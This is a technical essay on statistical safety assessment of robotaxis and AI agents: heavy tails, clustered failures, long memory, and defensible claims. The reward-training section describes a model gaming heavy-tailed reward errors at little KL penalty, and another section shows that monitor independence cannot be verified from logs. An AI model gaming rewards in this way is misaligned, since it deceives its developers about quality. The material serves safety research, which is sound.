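| Many copies fail from one cause | Robotaxi stoppages in 2025 and 2026 | Measured |
| Failures cluster over short spans | Groups of test questions that language models get wrong together | Measured in tests, plausible in use |
| Heavy tails in driving behaviour | Acceleration records of cars | Measured, but not for crashes or losses |
| Heavy-tailed supply of rare situations | An argument and scattered incidents | Plausible |
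| Heavy-tailed errors in training rewards | Two reward models, both apparently light-tailed | Plausible, with some evidence against |
| Heavy-tailed losses from AI failures | Distributions taken from other industries | Assumed |
| Long memory | A possible mechanism | Plausible, but unmeasured |

### A long supply of rare situations

Companies improve self-driving cars partly by driving them until something goes wrong, fixing the problem and repeating the process. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of such cars for about 30 years, argued in 2018 that this cycle may never make them safe enough. According to *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, a summary of his argument, the cycle could fail if surprises follow a heavy-tailed distribution. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, also by Koopman, compares driving data to a million lottery tickets, which probably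 include no jackpot although jackpots exist. Each kind of dangerous situation may be too rare to appear in the data, but there are so many kinds that their combined risk is large.

The heavy tail in this argument concerns how often different kinds of situation occur, not how much damage each one does. In a simple model, the k-th most common kind of surprise occurs with a frequency proportional to k^(−s), and engineers fix each kind perfectly after seeing it once. After n miles, the kinds they have not yet seen are mostly those that occur less than once in n miles, and their combined frequency falls only like n^(−(1−1/s)).

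| Frequencies of the different kinds | Extra driving needed to make surprises ten times rarer |
|---|---|
| Each kind half as common as the last | 10 times as many miles |
| s = 2 | 100 times |
| s = 1.5 | 1,000 times |
| s = 1.2 | 1,000,000 times |

Fixes are less reliable in practice than in the model. Koopman cites a school district that tried, without success, to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses.

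Liu and Feng object in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that the shape of the tail is not essential, because dangerous events are so rare that ordinary driving data contain almost no information about them, whatever their distribution. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that if one data point in a million is safety-critical, training on all the data makes the learning signal at least a million times more variable than training on the critical points alone.

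Rarity alone makes a low crash rate hard to verify, but in the table above, how quickly the rate falls as engineers fix the problems they find depends entirely on the shape of the tail. To determine that shape for real driving, someone would have to count how often new kinds of dangerous situation appear as mileage grows. Neither Koopman nor Liu and Feng provide such a count.

### Tails in driving data

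Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, did measure a tail, though not a tail of failures. They trained a neural network to predict a car's acceleration 0.2 seconds ahead, along with a standard deviation for the prediction. They then divided each prediction error by the predicted standard deviation and fitted the formula

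P(|error| > x) = (1 + x/a)^(1/k),

where a sets the scale and k is negative. For large x, this is a power law with tail index 1/|k|. Five of the nine automated-driving data sets give these values:

| Data set | Scale a | k | Tail index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 2 | 0.11 | −0.809 | 1.2 |
| OpenACC, ZalaZone track | 0.31 | −0.615 | 1.6 |
| Waymo | 4.1 | −0.230 | 4.3 |
| CATS | 7.3 | −0.112 | 8.9 |
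| MicroSimACC | 75 | −0.041 | 24 |

The first two would have infinite variance, while the last is hard to distinguish from an exponential. The formula also fits Argoverse 2 worst of the nine. When Chen and colleagues fixed the scale at 5 for every data set, the average |k| was 0.209 for automated cars and 0.210 for human drivers. Both values correspond to a tail index of 4.8 and a finite variance.

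A normal distribution understated the frequency of errors beyond five standard deviations by an average factor of 71,000. If the comparison used a standard normal curve, about 4% of the errors must have been that large. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 4% of any distribution can lie that far from its mean, so the network's predicted standard deviations were probably too small. Part of the understatement would then come from a wrong scale rather than a heavy tail.

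The power law made simulated traffic more realistic. With normally distributed errors, human-driven cars had no crashes in 35.3 million simulated miles, although real drivers have about two per million. With the power law, they had 3.1 per million, which is statistically compatible with the real rate. Automated cars had 1.3 per million, compared with a real-world range of 0.6 to 1.0. These results are reasonable evidence that extreme manoeuvres affect how often cars crash, but they don't give a tail index for the harm a crash causes, which depends on speed, who is hit and how many people are in the car.

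For losses from AI failures in general, the tail is usually an assumption. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, explains that data on the impact of AI are too scarce to fit distributions and proposes borrowing distributions from similar processes. For a warehouse robot, one would start from the records of older machines and add a small probability of an extreme failure, with a generalised Pareto tail for the losses. Experts would estimate both that probability and the tail parameter ξ until better data arrive. Raising ξ from 0.2 to 0.8 with the scale unchanged makes the average loss from an extreme failure four times as large.

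### Heavy tails in the reward used for training

A heavy tail can also do harm before anyone uses a system. Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second model, the reward model, scores their answers. The score is an imperfect measure of quality, so developers usually penalise the trained model for moving too far from the original. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the trained and original models' probabilities for the same answers differ.

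Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this penalty can fail when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. The trained model can raise its average reward as far as it likes, at almost no penalty, by giving a few answers with enormous scores slightly more often. Its answers need not be any better than before. For example, a reward of t with probability 10/t adds about 10 to the average. The cost of this change depends on how rare such rewards were in the original model:

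| Reward t | New probability | KL penalty, power law with α = 3 | KL penalty, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10 |

The penalty stays near 10 with an exponential tail, however extreme the answer, but shrinks towards zero with a power law as the answer becomes more extreme. Under a power law, a stricter limit on the penalty therefore only pushes the model towards rarer and more extreme answers.

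Kwa and colleagues then examined two openly available reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random text, and used the larger one to score 16,000 answers from a chat model. The scores for the chat model's answers looked approximately normal. The only ambiguous result was an outlier in one plot of the larger model's scores on random text, which could indicate a heavy tail. They also searched directly for high-scoring text but found none worth exploiting. If the chat model gave the best text from this search 1% of the time, its average reward would rise by less than 0.03, at a penalty of about 13.

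These results are reassuring about the two reward models, but they don't cover the signals that developers use to train today's agents, such as whether a program passes its tests or how much money a simulated business makes. Of these two signals, only the amount of money can have a heavy tail. Light-tailed scores also don't prove that the errors are light-tailed. And even if the errors are heavy-tailed, training may not find the harmful solution.

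*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces the KL divergence penalty with a Rényi divergence penalty, which is much larger when very rare answers become common. In the power-law example, a Rényi penalty of order 2 is 11.5 for the first change and 18.4 for the second, so the more extreme change now has the larger penalty. The paper's guarantee covers tails somewhat heavier than exponential, but not power laws.

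### Many miles on the same few days

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 400 years to drive that far.

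Both figures treat miles as independent trials of an unchanging system. Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher whom Chambers quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), accepts that this assumption is normally wrong but still finds the calculation useful, because if a claim fails even under ideal conditions, the evidence for it is certainly inadequate. Waymo had driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver by December 2025, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) notes that Waymo's record is too short to support claims about fatal crashes.

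In the same exchange, Derek Jones asks why the fleet should have only 100 cars, since 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. That works if the miles are independent, but cars that drive on the same days share the same storms, power cuts and software faults. Suppose a fleet drives a million miles a day, and all its deaths occur in ice storms that come once in 1,000 days and cause 11 deaths each. Its long-run death rate is about the same as human drivers'.

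| Fleet | Days to drive 275 million miles | Chance of no deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Independent miles | any number | 5% |
| 1 million miles a day, deaths only in ice storms | 275 | 76% |
| 10 million miles a day, deaths only in ice storms | 27.5 | 97% |

In the last row, the storm would cause 110 deaths because ten times as many cars are on the road. A larger fleet accumulates miles faster, but ice storms don't become more frequent, so the evidence about this risk depends on the number of days in the record rather than the number of miles.

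With suitable evidence from before the road test, the cautious Bayesian method in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) needs 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million. The method loses this advantage if deaths occur, and in an example with 43 deaths it needs 10 to 20 times as many miles as the alternatives.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extend this method to allow for doubt about independence. They list several reasons why failures may cluster, for example that driving conditions can suddenly worsen and cause a series of mistakes, or that a first failure can corrupt the software's internal state and make the next one more likely. Surprisingly, they also find that a very long record without failures can eventually lower an assessor's confidence.

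Suppose an assessor gives 90% probability to a rate of one death per 10 billion miles and 9% to one per 100 million, with independent miles in both cases. The remaining 1% goes to a car whose miles are perfectly correlated, which has a one in 100 million chance of failing on every mile and otherwise never fails. After a billion clean miles, the assessor's confidence in the lowest of the two independent rates rises from 90% to 98.8%. After 50 billion clean miles it falls to 38%, because even a car that safe would probably have had a fatal crash by then.

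The perfectly correlated car represents any reason a record would stay clean regardless of the car's quality, such as routes that are too easy or an operator who misses failures. An isolated failure rules out this explanation, so in some cases a record with a few failures supports more confidence than a perfect one. These results are about a model, and Salako and Zhao did not estimate the correlation from actual driving.

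### When a whole fleet stops

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it may proceed, and waits for the answer.

In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that its cars operated without notable problems in the early afternoon. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and replies slowed. Cars waiting for replies stood at intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it in most areas the next day.

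Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Over 96% ended when the car drove on by itself. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, so the total overstates failures at dark traffic lights. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires. SFCTA's figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis appears to count stops, since there were only 829 cars. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, also reports nearly 1,600 stoppages.

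The shared weakness was the queue for human help. Suppose remote workers can answer 20 requests a minute. At 15 requests a minute, hardly any car waits long. At 25, the queue grows by five cars a minute, and after 55 minutes 275 cars are waiting. One car's request has almost no effect on other cars until requests arrive faster than workers can answer them, and then each request delays all those behind it. Tests on single cars, or during smaller power cuts, when Waymo says its procedure worked, would not have revealed the problem.

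Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to tell the whole fleet about a power cut, so that cars need to ask less often. But fleets have continued to stop for other reasons:

- On 31 March 2026, more than a hundred of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis froze in the Chinese city of Wuhan. Gioino (2026) reports that some passengers were trapped for up to two hours. The police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).
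- On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a firework display in San Francisco. As ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) describes, some ran out of power and needed towing.
- On 18 November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several cars could not get through flooded streets and blocked traffic, as reported by Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*.

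The variety of causes fits Koopman's argument, since a remedy for power cuts doesn't help in a flood. But there are only a handful of incidents, and large ones are more likely to make the news. The number of cars per incident, from several to hundreds, might have a heavy tail, but four values are too few to estimate a tail index. An incident can't involve more cars than the fleet contains, so the maximum rises as companies add cars. Koopman advises companies to plan now for enough remote staff to handle hurricanes and earthquakes.

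### Shared and repeated errors in language models

There is less public evidence on how language model failures cluster in use, because a wrong answer is less visible than a stalled car. The clearest measurements come from tests such as DROP, where Anthropic's models tended to get related questions right or wrong together. Users who ask about the same subject in the same week may cause similar clusters.

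Millions of users may also share one model, so a faulty update reaches many of them at once. Attackers can also create a common cause of failure. A single rewording can make a harmful request far more likely to succeed, so anyone who posts such a wording online can quickly make a rare failure common. The failure rate measured the week before then does little to predict the rate the week after.

Even models from different companies may fail together, because they learn from overlapping data. This matters when one model checks another. Suppose the first model makes a harmful error in 5% of cases and the second misses 5% of those errors, so 0.25% of cases slip through. If the second model instead shares the blind spot behind half of the first model's errors, at least 2.5% slip through, ten times as many. A clean record for each model separately would not show whether they share a blind spot.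 Banks ran a similar risk when many of them relied on similar models.

In a long task, a model also builds on its own earlier output, so one mistake can lead to more. Suppose two models each make errors in 1% of steps, and each task has 100 steps. If the first model's errors are independent, it completes 37% of tasks without error and averages 1.6 errors in the rest. If each of the second model's errors has a 50% chance of being followed by another, it completes 60% of tasks without error but averages 2.5 errors in the rest. The second model would score higher on a test that counts only error-free tasks, although its failures are harder to recover from.

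These are all short-range dependence or common causes. A tester who counts the right unit can still average out their effects by sampling more independent conversations, tasks or updates.

### Long memory

No known study has estimated a Hurst exponent for the safety failures of an AI system, and the robotaxi stoppages do not provide an estimate. Long memory would mean that a bad month made failures slightly more likely even years later, whereas the cars in San Francisco failed together for a few hours and most of the service was back the next day.

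Hidden faults could produce this pattern. Suppose updates introduce faults at random times, and each fault stays in the system until someone finds it. Engineers find common faults quickly, but rare ones may survive for years. If the lifetimes of faults follow a power law with α = 1.5, the correlation between the numbers of faults present at two times k apart falls like k^(−0.5) for large k, which corresponds to H = 0.75. A heavy-tailed distribution of rare situations, as in Koopman's argument, could therefore also cause long memory.

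Nobody has measured the lifetimes of such faults either. The available records are short, and the systems behind them keep changing. A robotaxi company may double its fleet within a year and update its software many times, so its monthly count of stoppages would rise and fall over long periods even if the failures were independent of one another.

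## How can the tail and the dependence be checked, and what may be claimed when the check fails?

A tester can use plots and estimators to check whether a record contradicts the assumptions behind a bound. These checks cannot prove the assumptions, because a record contains no information about the tail beyond its largest loss or about correlation over spans longer than the record.

### Reading the tail

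The simplest check is a survival plot. For every loss x in the record, the tester plots the fraction of losses larger than x, with logarithmic scales on both axes. A power law gives a straight line with slope −α, and thinner tails bend downwards. The right-hand end matters most but has only a few points.

A mean-excess plot shows, for each threshold v, the average amount by which the losses above v exceed it. For a Pareto loss with tail index α, this average is v/(α − 1), so the line has slope 0.5 at α = 3 and slope 2 at α = 1.5. For an exponential loss, the line is flat. If α is 1 or less, the plot is misleading because the true mean excess is infinite but any record still gives finite points.

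The Hill estimator, published in 1975, gives a number. Take the k largest losses, X₍₁₎ to X₍ₖ₎, and use the next largest as the threshold. The estimate of α is 1 divided by

(1/k) · [ ln(X₍₁₎/X₍ₖ₊₁₎) + … + ln(X₍ₖ₎/X₍ₖ₊₁₎) ].

This works because the logarithm of a Pareto loss divided by the threshold has an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. For k independent large losses, the standard error of the estimate is about α/√k, so 100 such losses are enough to estimate an α of 1.5 to within about 0.3, or two standard errors.

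The tester still has to choose k. A small k makes the estimate noisy, while a large k includes ordinary losses that carry little information about the tail. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, review more than 40 ways to choose the threshold. The usual advice is to plot the estimate against k and look for a stable stretch, but they call this notoriously difficult because the plot moves much like a random walk. In their example of summer rainfall in Padua, the mean-excess plot seems to settle near 50 mm, but an automated version of the same method selects 13.58 mm, the lowest candidate. They also note that analysts often ignore the uncertainty from the choice of threshold.

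The standard error also assumes that the losses are independent. If one faulty update causes 20 similar losses, they are closer to one observation than to 20. For this reason, early users of threshold methods kept only the largest loss in each cluster.

Even a perfect fit to the recorded losses does not show how larger losses are distributed. Suppose losses follow a power law with α = 3 from a minimum of $1 up to $100, and one loss in a million exceeds $100. The mean loss is $1.50 if the same law continues above $100, but infinite if α drops to 1 there. A record of 100,000 losses has a 90% chance of containing none above $100, and no estimator can then distinguish the two cases. The proof of Bahadur and Savage's theorem uses the same kind of example.

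### Measuring the memory

An autocorrelation plot shows the correlation between observations k steps apart. On logarithmic scales, long memory gives a straight line with slope 2H − 2, but weak correlations are soon hard to distinguish from noise. For fractional Gaussian noise with H = 0.7 and 1,000 observations, the correlation falls below the usual noise limit of 0.06 after about 12 steps, even though the correlations beyond that point have an infinite sum.

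Averaging over blocks makes slow variation easier to see. When the blocks are made ten times as long, the variance of their averages falls to 10% of its previous value under short memory, but only to 63% at H = 0.9. The longest blocks are the most informative, but 1,000 observations contain only ten blocks of 100.

Slow trends can distort both checks. Detrended fluctuation analysis, which Chung-Kang Peng and colleagues introduced in 1994, removes some of them:

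1. Subtract the average from every observation and keep a running total.
2. Cut the running total into segments of length b and fit a straight line to each.
3. Compute the typical distance F(b) between the running total and these lines.
4. Repeat for several lengths and plot ln F(b) against ln b. For a stable series, the slope estimates H.

A straight line in the running total corresponds to a constant level in the original series, so step 2 removes each segment's level. Fitting curves instead of lines also removes trends within segments. The method gives a slope for any series, so the tester must also check that the points lie close to a line.

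Log-periodogram regression estimates d = H − 1/2 and gives a standard error for the estimate. The periodogram shows how the variance of a series is divided among cycles of different frequencies. Under long memory, the variance at a low frequency f grows like f^(−2d) as f approaches zero. The tester regresses the logarithm of the periodogram on ln f over the m lowest frequencies and divides the slope by −2 to estimate d. The standard error is π/√(24m). A larger m reduces it but includes faster cycles, where the power law may not hold. With the common choice of m = √T for T observations, halving the standard error takes 16 times as much data.

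### Rare shifts that look like long memory

In *Long Memory and Structural Change*, Diebold and Inoue (1999) simulated 10,000 observations of pure noise around a level that had a 1% chance of shifting at each step. Log-periodogram regression estimated the memory parameter d at 0.785, with a formula standard error of 0.064. An analyst would confidently reject both d = 0 (no long memory) and d = 1 (a random walk), even though the level was a random walk that rarely moved.

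A record can look like long memory even if the level does not wander. Suppose a system alternates between a good and a bad state, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching at each run. The correlation between its states k runs apart is 0.998^k. This is short-range dependence, but the correlation is still 0.82 after 100 runs. A record of a few thousand runs contains only a few switches and may look like long memory. Diebold and Inoue (2001), in *Long Memory and Regime Switching*, show that the confusion can persist however long the record becomes, provided that shifts become rarer as the record grows.

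Long memory can also be mistaken for a change in level. Standard tests for such a change compare earlier and later averages, and long memory makes these differ even when the level has not changed. *Testing for Change in Stochastic Volatility with Long Range Dependence* (2017) explains that long memory alters the behaviour of two common tests of this kind, and that correcting them usually requires unknown features of the dependence.

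The right response depends on whether the cause is a shift or long memory. After a shift, the tester should discard the older data. If 10,000 runs have followed the shift and are independent, the new estimate has the full precision of 10,000 runs. Under long memory with H = 0.9, the same 10,000 runs estimate the long-run average only about as precisely as six independent runs would, and discarding older data makes that estimate worse. A developer can look for the cause of a shift and undo it, but a bad stretch under long memory may have no single cause.

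One check is to cut the record at the suspected shift and estimate H again in each piece. The new estimates should still show long memory if it is real, but not if the shift alone produced it. They are less precise because each piece is shorter than the full record.

### What a single record can establish about mixing

Using a blocking argument requires knowing how fast a process mixes. Khaleghi and Lugosi (2021), in *Inferring the mixing properties of an ergodic process*, proved that one can estimate the sum of the mixing coefficients over all gaps from a single record if the process is stationary (its distribution does not change over time) and ergodic (its long-run frequencies settle at fixed values). Their estimator compares how often pairs of patterns occur together with how often they would if they were independent, using longer and finer patterns as the record grows. The estimate converges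 to the sum, or grows without limit if the sum is infinite. The method also gives a test, correct in the long run, of whether the observations in a series are independent.

They left open the case of φ-mixing, a stricter condition that compares the probability of a future event with its probability given a past event. This comparison is unstable when the past event is very rare. *Strongly Consistent Estimation of the Extended ℓ₁-Sum of φ-Mixing Coefficients from a Single Trajectory* (Yao, 2026) solved this by ignoring past events below a minimum frequency and lowering that minimum as the record grows.

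These theorems don't give a required record length. Khaleghi and Lugosi's proof contains an error bound for finite records, but it is far too loose to use. Even for pass-or-fail results and patterns of three successive runs, the bound requires more than 10^43 runs to estimate one coefficient to within 0.1 with 95% confidence if the coefficients sum to 1. The bound also depends on that sum, which is unknown. An estimate of 40 for the sum after a million runs might settle at 50 or keep growing forever.

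Ryabko (2019) explains in *Asymptotic nonparametric statistical analysis of stationary time series* that observed frequencies in a stationary ergodic process can approach their true values arbitrarily slowly, so no method can bound its probability of error after a finite time without a further assumption. Ryabko concludes that mixing assumptions cannot be verified when the alternative is as general as stationarity.

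Ryabko reports that no algorithm can reliably decide, even with unlimited data, whether a record contains a change from one stationary ergodic process to another. If a tester already knows that there was exactly one change, an algorithm can estimate where it occurred. The date of a software update is therefore valuable information that the failure record may not contain.

A similar result applies when one model monitors another. *Independence Is Not Always Consistently Testable* (Yao, 2026) considers two series that are jointly stationary and ergodic. It shows that any test that eventually detects every form of dependence between them must also raise false alarms for some independent pair, and that the probability of a false alarm for that pair keeps returning to about one half or more as the record grows. Without further assumptions, a developer therefore can't establish from paired logs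 that a model and its monitor fail independently.

### An audit of 100,000 agent tasks

In this invented example, an AI agent pays 100 invoices an hour, and its developer has logged the time and loss of each task for 1,000 hours. The developer wants to promise an average loss below $20 per task.

The record contains 400 losses above $1,000, or 0.4% of tasks. They average $2,500, and the largest is $45,000. They add $10 to the average loss per task, and smaller losses add $2. The standard deviation of the loss per task is $240, so the textbook 95% upper limit on the mean is about $13. This limit seems to support the promise easily.

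The Hill estimator gives a less comfortable answer:

| Losses used | Estimate of α | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 largest | 1.6 | 0.08 | 1.4 to 1.8 |
| 100 largest | 1.4 | 0.14 | 1.1 to 1.7 |
| 20 largest | 1.3 | 0.29 | 0.7 to 1.9 |

All three intervals lie below 2, so the variance is infinite and the textbook formula does not apply. The last interval also allows an infinite mean.

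To check dependence, the developer counts the large losses in each hour. The counts average 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.65. Log-periodogram regression over the 32 lowest frequencies gives H = 0.7 with a standard error of 0.11, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.48 to 0.92. The record is therefore compatible with anything from no long memory to very strong long memory.

The developer can now recompute the limit for different values of α and H:

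1. If hourly counts have the same memory as fractional Gaussian noise, their average over 1,000 hours has a standard error of 0.65 · 1000^(H−1).
2. Adding 1.645 standard errors to 0.4 gives an approximate 95% upper limit on the number of large losses per 100 tasks.
3. If losses above $1,000 follow a Pareto distribution, they average α/(α − 1) times $1,000. Multiply this by the frequency from step 2 and add $2 for the smaller losses.

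| | H = 0.5 | H = 0.7 | H = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1.6 | $14 | $16 | $27 |
| α = 1.4 | $17 | $21 | $35 |
| α = 1.15 | $35 | $43 | $74 |

The promise holds for only three of the nine pairs of α and H. Each limit is calculated as if α and H were known, using a normal approximation that is poor at H = 0.9. The table therefore shows how sensitive the claim is to α and H, but even its largest figure is not a confidence bound with δ = 5%.

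The log also records that the developer updated the agent after hour 600. There were 180 large losses in the 600 hours before the update and 220 in the 400 hours after it, so the rate rose from 0.30% to 0.55% of tasks. This increase is about six standard errors and almost certainly real if the hours are independent, but only about two standard errors if H is 0.7. If separate estimates gave H = 0.52 before the update and 0.56 after it, with standard errors of 0.13 and 0.14, they would point towards a shift in the rate, but neither would rule out 0.7.

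If the update caused a shift, only the last 400 hours describe the current agent. If the developer treats those hours as independent, the limits become $18, $23 and $49 for the three values of α. These limits are higher than those for H = 0.7, even though the developer no longer assumes long memory, because they exclude the better results from before the update. The developer could also return to the old version, which would help if the update caused a shift but not if the bad stretch was due to long memory.

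### What to claim when the answer is unclear

The developer can make the tail matter less by limiting how much the agent can lose. Suppose the payment system blocks the agent from paying more than $5,000 on any invoice, so that no single loss exceeds $5,000. Across the three values of α, the average large loss is then about $2,030 to $2,430, compared with $2,670 to $7,670 without the cap. At H = 0.7, the limit on the mean is $13 to $15, which meets the promise. At H = 0.9, it is still $21 to $25, because capping each loss does not reduce dependence. People also have to handle the larger invoices, and the cap has to cover repeated payments, or the agent could lose $50,000 in ten steps. For harms such as leaked records or dangerous advice, the developer may have no comparable limit to impose.

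A claim about how often losses exceed a fixed amount does not depend on how heavy the tail is beyond that amount. The developer could say that at most 0.53% of tasks lose more than $1,000 if H is 0.7, or 0.94% if H is 0.9. This is easier to defend, but a customer can't use it to work out how much money to set aside for losses. The developer should state that the claim places no limit on the size of those losses.

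Another option is to publish the largest figure in the table, $74, along with the range of α and H behind it. This guards against more possibilities, but the figure could still be too low if the tail is heavier or the memory stronger than that range allows. It may also be needlessly cautious. If α is 1.6 and the true rate of large losses is 0.4%, the average loss is less than $13. If the clerks who would otherwise pay the invoices lose $25 per task, delaying the agent then costs about $1,200 an hour. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, note the extreme case, in which a safety layer meets its guarantee by blocking every action.

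The developer could instead limit the claim to the current version and the next 200 hours, and keep counting large losses. Recent results are a better guide to the near future than to the long run, both after a shift and under long memory. But if the rate doubled from 0.55 to 1.1 large losses an hour, it might take a day to distinguish the change from chance, and about 13 extra losses would occur in that time. With α = 1.6 these would average $2,670 each, or about $35,000 in total. A bank that counts exceedances has the same delay, and neither count warns of a single enormous loss. Replacing the underlying model also requires fresh estimates from new records, as Bensalem and colleagues point out. A developer who updates every 400 hours will never have 1,000 hours of data on one version.

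If the developer can't defend any of these claims, they can withdraw the number and describe specific disasters instead. For example, a fault that makes the agent pay every invoice to the wrong account for an hour would lose $500,000 if the agent paid 100 invoices of $5,000 each in that time. A customer can use this to decide how much money to hold in reserve and how quickly someone must be able to stop the agent. Like a bank's stress test, the description gives no probability, so it can't show that one system is safer than another.

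Whichever claim the developer chooses should include its assumptions. Bensalem and colleagues propose contracts for AI agents, each of which guarantees a behaviour with a stated probability as long as a stated assumption holds. Contracts can be combined even when failures are dependent. If three layers of protection each work with probability 99%, all three work together with probability at least 97%. The 99% is hard to establish because each step of an agent's work depends on earlier ones. Bensalem and colleagues list martingale bounds, mixing bounds and versions of conformal prediction as partial remedies, but report that nobody has yet extended them to this setting. They also propose contracts that weaken gradually as conditions move away from the assumptions. This requires a measure of how far conditions have moved, which does not yet exist for the meaning of language.

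A contract for the invoice agent could promise an average loss below $15 per task, assuming that the agent's version and the mix of invoices stay the same, no loss exceeds $5,000, α is at least 1.15 and H is at most 0.7. The payment system can enforce the $5,000 cap, and the developer can check the version and the mix of invoices every day. The developer cannot confirm the limit on H from the 1,000-hour record, so the customer has to decide whether to accept that assumption.
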